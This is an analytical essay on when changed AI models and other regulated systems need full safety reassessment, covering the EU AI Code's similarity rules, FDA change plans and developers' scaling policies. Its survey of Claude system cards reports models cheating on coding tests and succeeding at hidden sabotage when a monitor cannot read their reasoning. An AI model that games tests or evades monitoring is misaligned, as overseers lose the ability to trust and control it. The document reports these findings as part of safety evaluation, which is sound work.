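Other parts of the regulation make it hard to reopen the question. Once a system has passed the full process, no other assessor may dispute its safety report in a new assessment of the same system. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, recognition of the report depends on the same conditions of use and equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. The rule against disputes prevents companies from paying repeatedly for the same work, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. An assessor also may not insist on a direct estimate of risk if the company prefers a comparison.

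The main drawback is that when standards rise, a popular reference may suddenly stop qualifying, and every company that relied on it then needs other evidence.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Reviewers can also assess a range of future versions at once. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices. It describes the FDA's version of this approach, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer specifies how it intends to modify an AI model, how it will validate each modification and how it will reverse an update that makes the model worse. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

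Whether such a plan prevents drift depends on how the manufacturer states its bounds. If a plan allows retraining as long as the program still finds at least 90% of tumors, every future version must meet the same minimum. A plan that instead allowed each version to find up to 1 percentage point fewer tumors than the last would approve in advance a chain of small declines that could add up.

US law also keeps changes made under these plans out of the longer chain of predicates. Only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before the planned changes may serve as a predicate for another device. If a manufacturer makes ten planned updates to its device, a competitor can't use the updated version as a predicate.

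The manufacturer has to produce evidence about versions it may never build, and it can plan only for changes it foresees. Some of the most harmful changes happen outside the AI model. Rotalinti and colleagues cite an evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening. A software update to the mammography equipment subtly altered the images, and the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled. The AI model had not changed, so a plan that covered only model updates would not have applied. Monitoring, which Rotalinti and colleagues consider a requirement of these plans, could have caught the problem.

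### Reassessing on a schedule

All these rules depend on someone noticing a change and judging its size, whereas a scheduled review happens regardless. European Union law, for example, requires nuclear plant operators to reassess their plants' safety at least every ten years, even if they believe nothing important has changed. The EU rail regulation applies the same idea to some of the assessors, whose official recognition lasts at most five years.

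A scheduled reassessment can catch context drift that no release would reveal, but how soon it is needed depends on the kind of drift. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift, such as that caused by an aging population, might take 5 to 10 years, while a new clinical guideline can change a model's performance within days or weeks. A review every ten years might catch the effects of an aging population in time, but it would be far too late for those of a new guideline.

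Scheduled assessments waste effort on systems that have barely changed and can fall behind systems that change quickly. A yearly assessment covers one link of the chain if the developer releases once a year, and twelve if it releases every month. Reviewers may also save time by checking only what has changed since the last assessment, which makes the new one another predecessor comparison with a longer gap.

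### When each rule would act

In the hazard-score example, the fully assessed version scores 20, the limit is 35 and every release adds 2 points, so the eighth release is the first to exceed the limit. The table shows when each rule would trigger a full assessment. A full assessment compares the version's own score with the limit, and a version that passes becomes the new baseline. The settings are illustrative because most of the real provisions don't specify such numbers.

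| Rule | Setting | Full assessment at release | Eighth release, score 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last fully assessed version | Margin of 2 points | 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Stopped |
| Bar references accepted by similarity | Margin of 2 points | 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Stopped |
| Add up insignificant changes | A total above 5 points is significant | 3, 6 and 9 | Goes into use |
| Reference must merit approval today | Reference must score 35 or less | 9 | Goes into use |
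| Approve a range in advance | Scores up to 28, then up to 34 | 5 and 8 | Stopped |
| Reassess on a schedule | Every five releases | 5 and 10 | Goes into use |

The rule on adding up changes fails here because the total returns to zero after each assessment. The sixth release passes with a score of 32, which is 3 points below the limit of 35, but the developer may again add up to 5 points without another assessment. A safer rule would allow 5 points or the remaining distance to the limit, whichever is smaller. An anchored comparison needs the same correction. If a fully assessed version scored 34, a margin of 2 would let its successor reach 36, which is over the limit.

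The rule that the reference must merit approval takes effect one release too late. When the developer proposes the eighth release, the reference is the seventh, which scores 34 and is still acceptable. The rule excludes the eighth as a reference only after customers have it. Requiring references to score 33 or less would solve this, because no version within 2 points of such a reference could exceed the limit.

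With a fixed schedule, the score is over the limit for two releases before anyone finds out. The interval between assessments should instead depend on how far the score is below the limit. At 2 points per release, a version scoring 20 can have seven successors before it needs a new assessment, but a version scoring 30 can have only two.

The first row also assumes that the developer's baseline had a full assessment. In the FDA's version of the rule, the second release would trigger a new submission, but reviewers might clear it by comparing it with a predicate. They could then clear the eighth release the same way. Welch's rule for worsening flight conditions, applied to this score, would take effect at the fourth release, when fewer than half of the original 15 points remain.

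### When the baseline is out of date

An anchor can become too old to be informative. Under the FDA's guidance, the baseline can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, if the manufacturer has never had a later version cleared, and a comparison with a device that old may reveal very little about modern software.

Running the old and new versions side by side on current data can fail to reveal a change that affects both. If the developer of the breast-screening system had done this after the scanner update, both versions might have recalled three times as many women as before, and the comparison would have shown no difference between them. To see the change, the developer would also have needed the results recorded at the original assessment, or a fixed ceiling on the recall rate.

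Rotalinti and colleagues note that models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, do poorly in hospitals that define it differently from the hospitals where the models were trained. If the definition changes between two assessments, the recorded score and the new one no longer measure the same thing.

This is a sound objection to keeping the same anchor forever. It doesn't support going back to predecessor comparisons, because the predecessor's approval rests on the same outdated evidence. An uninformative baseline is a reason for a new full assessment. Until that assessment is done, a developer can usefully make both comparisons, using the predecessor to find which update caused a change and the anchor to measure the total change.

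### Adding up different kinds of change

A limit on total change requires adding up individual changes, but in practice these rarely share a unit. Even for a single medical model, Rotalinti and colleagues find no universal measure of drift. A developer could measure the loss of accuracy, the error in the predicted risks or the number of patients whose treatment would change.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, and the population gets older. Many more people now exceed 10%, so the number receiving treatment could rise sharply. But the model may still rank patients correctly. If so, the usual measure of how well it separates high-risk from low-risk patients would hardly change, and a drift budget based on that measure would record almost no drift.

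For software, the FDA advises that traditional statistics can't determine the probability of a failure, because software failures come from design faults rather than random wear. If the manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. But severities can't usefully be added across changes. Ten changes that could each cause a broken arm are more dangerous than one, even though the worst outcome of each is still a broken arm.

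The rail regulation avoids the problem by leaving the total to expert judgment, which makes the rule easier to apply but harder to enforce. A better compromise is to keep a separate total, with its own limit, for each important hazard, so that lower risk from one can't offset higher risk from another. The developer would still need to look more broadly at how the changes interact, because separate totals don't measure that.

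The limits themselves may also need to change. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance but updating them as the consequences of drift become clearer, because harm to patients may appear only after a delay. This is reasonable, but the safety standard itself can drift unless reviewers relax a threshold only when they have new evidence about the harm.

### Safety fixes that have to wait

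Burdensome reassessment can discourage the changes that reviewers most want. Under the FDA's guidance, a change meant to improve safety significantly probably needs a new submission, because significant effects count whether they are good or bad. The manufacturer can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it, so a repair for a dangerous fault may have to wait, while a cosmetic change can be released immediately. A manufacturer might choose a weaker fix that stays below the threshold, or put the fix off until the next major version.

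The guidance usually doesn't require a new submission for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity, for one that only returns the software to its cleared specification, or for a backup safeguard against a hazard that the device already controls well. A new safeguard that is needed to prevent serious harm still requires clearance. If a package contains one change that needs clearance and several that don't, the manufacturer can release the others without waiting, provided they work independently of that change.

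Exempting every safety fix from these limits would be a mistake, because fixes can introduce new hazards, as NASA's stronger leak test did on the shuttle's boosters. Small changes can also add up even when each is intended to improve safety.

For urgent faults, reviewers could provisionally approve a fix and set a date for the full assessment. The fix would count toward the total accumulated change from its release, and the approval would lapse if the developer missed the date. Jaradat and Graydon's method of labeling evidence could also reduce the work of reassessment, though it would help much less with a retrained neural network.

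## Which earlier AI model serves as the baseline

The EU's similarity rule for the most advanced AI models is unusually specific about which earlier model may serve as the baseline. The rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to show developers how they can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that those who follow the Code comply with the Act.

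The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the Code's rules for models with "systemic risk". Before releasing such a model, a developer has to identify the large-scale harms it could cause, analyze each one and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. Developers must always consider four risks: large cyberattacks, mass manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers describe the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This "full process" is the Code's nearest equivalent to a full assessment.

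Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Both terms apply to one risk at a time, so a model can be similar to its reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

### The two definitions

A reference model must either have completed the full process, with its risks judged acceptable and its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about models they built. Another company's model can qualify, for instance if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full process itself, including the model's parameters. There must also be no other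 reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the developer doesn't foresee any way for the harm to happen that is materially different from those that apply to the reference.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on "light-weight" benchmarks, which are quick standard tests. These must cover both general ability and abilities relevant to the risk.
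- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

Under the second condition, scores may exceed the reference model's by a negligible margin of error, and the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Some tolerance is necessary because if two equally capable models were tested on ten benchmarks with independent random errors, the newer one would score lower on all ten only about one time in a thousand.

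The Code also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in a non-inferiority test, so the developer would gain nothing by testing carelessly.

The benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, but the risk also depends on how it tends to behave. The first section described a comparison of nine product families in which four newer models misbehaved more often than the older ones. The third condition covers such a change only if the developer knows about it or has reason to suspect it.

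### Why a chain is hard to build

Under these definitions, a model that claims similar status must be compared directly with a reference model, and several models can share the same reference. Suppose model A completes the full process and is followed by models B and C. On a test of hacking skill, the three score 60, 61 and 62, and a rise of up to 1 point counts as minor. B can claim similar status because it is only 1 point above A. C is only 1 point above B, but it can't claim similar status because it has to be compared with A, and it is 2 points above A.

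B would be a valid reference for C only if B had completed the full process. Unlike Welch's guide for spacecraft, the Code doesn't explicitly bar references that were themselves accepted by similarity. Every model has to go through the full process before release, and the main exemption for similar models is in the rules for one step. A developer could therefore argue that B qualifies because it has completed every step that applied to it and the AI Office has its report.

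Another clause counts against this argument. If B's reference loses its status, B's developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies the developer hadn't completed them before. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. B should therefore not count as a reference, but the AI Office could remove the doubt by saying so in one sentence.

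The doubt is greater when a model has similar status for only some risks. Suppose outside experts test B's hacking skills, but B's developer claims similar status for biological weapons. B's evidence on biological weapons would then rest partly on its likeness to A, but it would be easy to treat B as a reference for every risk because it has had most of the full process.

### What similar status saves

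If a model has similar status, its developer may skip four things:

- **Outside testing before release.** Independent evaluators normally have to test a model for each systemic risk, unless the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.
- **Outside access after release.** Developers normally have to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards.
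- **A public summary.** Developers otherwise publish a shortened Model Report when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.
- **Updates every six months.** The AI Office otherwise receives a new report at least this often for each developer's most capable models.

The first two exemptions apply only to the risks for which the model is similar. The developer can skip the six-monthly updates if it shows similarity for every risk it has identified. It can also skip an update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

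The developer must still give the AI Office a Model Report explaining how both the reference model and the new model meet the criteria. Internal testing isn't on the list of exemptions, although the mention of "reduced" parts leaves some doubt about how thorough it has to be. The developer is therefore mainly spared independent scrutiny. This is awkward because outside evaluators are the people most likely to discover that a claim of similarity is wrong.

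It isn't publicly clear whether any developer has used this route. The justification goes to the AI Office, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report. Much depends on how the AI Office interprets "minor" and "material", since the Code gives no number for either. The experts who led the drafting recommended that the office issue continuing guidance on how to comply.

### References from before July 2025

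A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can be a reference without having completed the Code's process. The only safeguards are that the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think it unacceptable. Such grounds may be missing because nobody looked hard for a danger. US medical device law made a similar choice in 1976, when it let devices already on sale serve as the starting point for new ones.

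The consequences shouldn't last as long for AI, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the kind of model the chapter covered in July 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so none of these three could serve as their reference. The exemption is now mostly useful for smaller and cheaper models.

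Even then, a low price can change the risk. If a new model is as capable as o3 but costs a hundredth as much to run, criminals could use it for attacks that were previously too expensive, and the benchmark scores wouldn't show this. The Code lists the number of users and the scale of use among the sources of systemic risk, so the developer should consider price when it looks for materially different ways harm could happen.

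Old reference models may also go a long time without a scheduled check. The six-monthly updates apply only to a developer's most capable models, and a model that served as a reference two years ago is probably no longer one of them. The similar model is also exempt from these updates. Developers must still update a report when they have reasonable grounds to believe its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or an improvement in testing methods. They must also review their safety framework at least once a year, but that review covers their procedures rather than each old model.

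### Assessments that are "still appropriate"

A rule outside Appendix 2 leaves more room for drift. When a developer carries out the full process, it doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This is sensible for a test whose result can't have changed, but it also means a model can complete the full process, and so become a reference, with some evidence that nobody has updated for several versions.

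For example, a developer tests whether version 1 of a model can help with biological weapons. Version 2 is better at programming, but its knowledge of biology seems almost unchanged, so the developer reuses the test result. Version 3 seems close to version 2 in biology, so the developer reuses the result again. All three versions have formally completed the full process, but only version 1 took the biology test, so the documents that were supposed to prevent a chain of similarity arguments now contain one.

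This permission covers earlier assessments of the *same* model, so it matters when a new version counts as a new model. Separate guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) A developer could therefore spend a year improving a model after pretraining, release several versions under different names, and carry old results forward from one version to the next.

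The Code limits cumulative drift by requiring each Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update and the full process behind it before releasing the changed version. The baseline for this trigger is the justification in the current report, so changes since that report add up.

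The limits would work better if developers labeled each result with the version that produced it, as Jaradat and Graydon proposed for other kinds of system. The developer of version 3 could then see that the biology test was run on version 1, and would have to ask whether it was still appropriate after all the changes since.

### When a reference loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference was less safe than its developer believed, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the work it skipped for those models. This is stricter than the 510(k) rule on recalled predicates.

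Six months is still a long time for a model in wide use, and the clause doesn't require the developer to withdraw the similar models while it looks for new evidence. A separate rule requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are no longer acceptable. But a comparison can stop being good evidence that a model is safe before the developer has any proof that the model is dangerous. In that case, the model can stay on the market for the six months.

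A star also concentrates this problem. If ten models rely on one reference and it is disqualified, all ten lose their support together, and the developer may have to arrange outside testing for all of them at once. Any replacement has to meet the same criteria, and the developer should also check it for the fault that disqualified the first reference. Under that pressure, it would be tempting to accept another old model because it happens to score high enough.

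### Anthropic's triggers

Developers also have their own policies for deciding when to reassess. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 2026, promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. The reports follow a schedule and estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, so they need no baseline.

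Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. The baseline is therefore the most capable model analyzed, which may be older than the last release. Suppose that model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a rise of 10 points is significant, and each release adds 4. The third release scores 112, which triggers an analysis if Anthropic didn't analyze the first two.

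But an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, also counts. If every release came with such an analysis, the baseline would rise to 104 and then 108, and no release would be significantly more capable than the last analyzed model. This is harmless if each system card contains a thorough analysis. However, Anthropic aims to hold its Risk Reports to a higher standard than its system cards, so a less rigorous assessment can reset the baseline for a more rigorous one. The next scheduled report would limit the resulting drift to a few months.

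An earlier promise avoided this problem by naming the baseline. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the company committed at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The comparison would still be with Opus 4.5 however many models came later. Anthropic made this promise because ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder, and its judgments had become more subjective than it liked.

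The current version of that threshold also has a fixed baseline. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to the research, if automation is plausibly a main cause. The rate must also be double what the company would otherwise expect. If progress became 20% faster every year, it would be twice as fast as the original rate after four years, even though it never came close to doubling in a single year.

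In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Comparing two models could not have produced this result, because the threshold concerns how fast the whole series of models progresses.

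Changing a threshold can also cause standard drift. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026. The July revision made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic explains the reason and lists the change in a public changelog, so outsiders can at least check whether the new definition reflects better understanding or postpones a decision.

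Even a scheduled report can rely partly on similarity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that the models it covers are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning undesirable goals that testing has missed. One argument is based on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and another on an assessment of the covered models themselves. A reviewer who used one of the covered models as a baseline should ask how strong the case would be without the argument from experience.

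The policy is weaker than the EU Code on outside review. It requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that outside researchers would need, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

### Triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applied to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, if an existing safeguards report didn't cover the associated risks. The thresholds are fixed levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological weapons. The framework therefore compared each model with a fixed limit and with the last relevant report. It also covered incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" capability gains.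 This criterion is vaguer because a gain could be measured from the previous update or from the last tested model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a risk assessment before a frontier model's first external release. Later versions of the model needed another if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This also leaves open which earlier model is the baseline. An earlier edition of the framework also used alert thresholds, set low enough to warn developers before a model could reach a dangerous level between two rounds of tests.

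### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

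The law's baseline is "an existing frontier model", which could be the version released last week. The wording seems to allow comparison with either the previous model or a fixed earlier one, so whether the law permits a chain of comparisons depends on the developer's own framework. These frameworks are public, so readers can check which baseline a company has chosen.

The AI Act's rules for modified systems are more definite about the baseline. A system for a high-risk use such as hiring needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is broadly a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans and has the same weakness.

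A different rule applies when one company modifies another's general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifying company normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The baseline is the original model, but the threshold applies to each company's modification separately, so two companies could each add 30% in turn without either exceeding it.

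| Rule | What triggers new work | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, similar status | A material increase in risk or capability | A model that completed the full process, or one on the market before July 2025 |
| EU Code, report updates | Grounds to doubt the existing justification, or six months for the most capable models | The current Model Report |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Three to six months | None, because the trigger is a schedule |
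| Anthropic, extra analyses | Significantly greater capability | The most capable model already analyzed in public |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching an uncovered threshold | A fixed threshold and existing reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | An earlier version, without saying which |
| SB 53 | A substantial modification | An existing model, with the details left to the developer |
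| EU guidelines for modified models | More than a third of the original computing power | The original model |

### Why computing power is a poor measure of change

Early safety policies often measured change by computing power, because engineers can count it before testing a model. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI once planned new evaluations at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

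A trigger based on effective compute limits drift only if engineers measure growth from the last assessment. For example, four releases that each increase effective compute by 50% raise it about fivefold in total. That is enough to trigger a fourfold rule, although no single release would.

Anthropic completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. It also admitted that one set of tests hadn't been designed to establish the required sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, and its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

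Computing power has since become a worse guide to capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. A developer can therefore make a much more capable model without using more computing power, and the change would not set off a trigger that counted only operations.

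This creates a problem for SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with *more* than 10^26 operations. The law sensibly counts later fine-tuning and other modifications along with the original training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into steps. But Anthropic's figure apparently includes those later stages, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would then fall outside the law's definition, and its rule on substantial modifications wouldn't cover them. The largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold.

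The AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, so it should cover many models that SB 53 misses. But it risks covering too many. The Code's drafters warned that hundreds of models might soon pass 10^25, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability.

Pretraining loss is a possible alternative to computing power. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more hardware. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks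 in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code and learn from the results.

Three Claude models show how much this stage can matter. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A trigger based on loss would have treated them as nearly identical. If a reviewer allowed a margin of 7 points on the index, both successors would pass predecessor comparisons, with rises of 3 and 7 points, but 3.7 would fail an anchored comparison because it scored 10 points above 3.5.

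The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. These comparisons are rough because the evaluation settings varied. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of capability hasn't sped up nearly as much, and researchers don't agree on why.

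Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone might also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can bring its own safety problems. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of finished models, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the developers' internal work.

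Measuring capability directly is the best of these options, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. This matters for the EU's similarity rule, which relies on quick benchmarks. If a reference model already scores 98% on a test, a much more capable successor can gain at most 2 percentage points. The developer might then record only a minor increase, so it needs to choose tests that are still difficult for the reference model.

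## Do rapid AI releases form such chains?

Company policies set out when a developer should reassess a model, but whether releases form chains in practice depends on what developers tested and which earlier models they relied on. Anthropic is the easiest developer to check, because it publishes a system card with each major release and usually names the models it compared. Anthropic (2026) summarizes the cards on its Transparency Hub, which covers 19 models released between February 2025 and October 2026, twelve of them in 2026.

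From smallest to largest, the Claude models are called Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. Fable is Mythos with stronger safeguards, so I count each Mythos and Fable pair as one model. Anthropic tests for two levels of weapons ability. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic has a separate threshold for automating AI research.

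The table lists the main tests that Anthropic or outside testers ran on each release, and the conclusions that relied on another model. Red-teaming means having people probe a model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses.

| Release | Main new tests | What relied on another model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Two human trials on bioweapons planning; autonomy and hacking tests | No autonomy threshold crossed beyond those 3.5 Sonnet had reached |
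| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Human trials, expert evaluations, first broad alignment assessment | Little |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Automated tests | No new assessment required, because it was close to Opus 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Biology, autonomy and hacking tests; survey of 7 researchers | Not "notably more capable" than the last comprehensively assessed model |
| Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Biology, autonomy and hacking tests | Lighter safeguards, because it mostly scored below Sonnet 4 |
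| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Comprehensive assessment, including an expert trial | Little |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Virology trial, expert red-teaming, survey of 16 researchers | Little |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Automated tests | Same safeguards as Opus 4.6, because it scored no higher |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Broad assessment, with hacking tests on real software | Little |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Weapons, autonomy and alignment tests | Less capable than Mythos Preview; alignment similar to Opus 4.6 |
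| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Weapons, autonomy and alignment tests; public attack contest | Less capable than Mythos Preview; alignment similar to Opus 4.7 |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Misuse tests; attacks on the new safeguards | Most outside attacks used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Automated research tests; alignment tests | Weaker at AI research than Mythos 5; weapons risk treated like Sonnet 4.6 |
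| Opus 5, July 2026 | Automated biology tests; alignment tests | No more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Expert red-teaming in biology; outside tests of research ability | Research ability close to Mythos 5 and Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Expert red-teaming in biology; outside tests of research ability | Ability to develop new weapons similar to Mythos 5.1 |
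| Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Automated biology tests; tests of hidden sabotage | Below the higher thresholds, because Opus 5.5 was |
| Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | Automated biology tests; tests of hidden sabotage | Below the higher thresholds, because stronger models were |

### One model accepted as an incremental change

The clearest similarity argument in the series is for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) concludes that Opus 4.1 was an incremental improvement on Opus 4, released three months earlier, and didn't meet that standard. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but no trials with human participants. It also arranged no new tests by government partners before release, because it considered their work on Opus 4 still relevant.

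Most results for Opus 4.1 were close to those for Opus 4. It gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27%. But on coding problems that tempt a model to cheat, the rate of detected cheating rose from 9% to 12%, and Anthropic thought Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

The addendum also corrects an error in the baseline. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%. Compared with the wrong figure, Opus 4.1 would have appeared to cheat more than three times as often as Opus 4, when the two rates were about the same.

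Anthropic then used Opus 4.1 as a comparator for the biology tests of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This did not start a long chain, because both models were also tested directly in biology, and Opus 4.5 had a comprehensive assessment six months after Opus 4. A reviewer would therefore have to go back only a few releases to find direct evidence.

### Arguing from a stronger model

Many of the later arguments rely on a model being less capable than another, rather than similar to it. Anthropic tests its most capable model thoroughly, finds that it doesn't reach a threshold, and infers that a less capable model doesn't either. This argument is better because "no more capable than" is transitive, unlike "about as capable as". Several less capable models can also be compared directly with the same reference model, forming a star instead of a chain.

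But the comparison has to hold for each relevant ability. Haiku 5.5 is much weaker overall than Mythos 5.1, but it did better on part of a test on predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic investigated further and found that Haiku struggled to use these predictions to design new sequences.

Being less capable also doesn't prevent a model from behaving in unintended ways. Anthropic acknowledges this and tested separately whether Haiku 5.5 could carry out hidden sabotage. On one test, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time when an automated monitor couldn't read its reasoning, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

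Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, whereas Opus 4.7 and 4.8 went on general release. Being weaker than Mythos Preview was therefore not enough to show that they were safe for everyone to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 adds two risks from wider access: the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

The choice of biology safeguards comes closer to a chain. Opus 5 kept the protections of Opus 4.8 despite significant gains on automated tests related to new weapons. It performed about as well on those tests as Mythos 5, which had broader protections, but Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Sonnet 5.5 then received the same safeguards as Opus 5 because Anthropic judged it similar or weaker in this area. But Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the broader protections.

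Similarity to an earlier model can also be a reason to apply safeguards. Anthropic isn't sure that any of its models reaches the lower weapons threshold, but once it has treated one model as reaching it, it does the same for new models that are at least as capable. OpenAI likewise gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the biology safeguards it used for GPT-5. Errors in this kind of chain lead to unnecessary safeguards.

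### Alignment compared from one model to the next

Anthropic's 2026 descriptions of its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) read much like a chain. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 similar to Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 similar to Opus 4.7. It then described Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

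But most of the evidence behind these descriptions was new. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran simulated conversations, monitored the model's use inside the company and studied its internal workings. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested it. A reviewer who distrusted the comparison with Opus 4.7 could have judged Opus 4.8 on those results alone.

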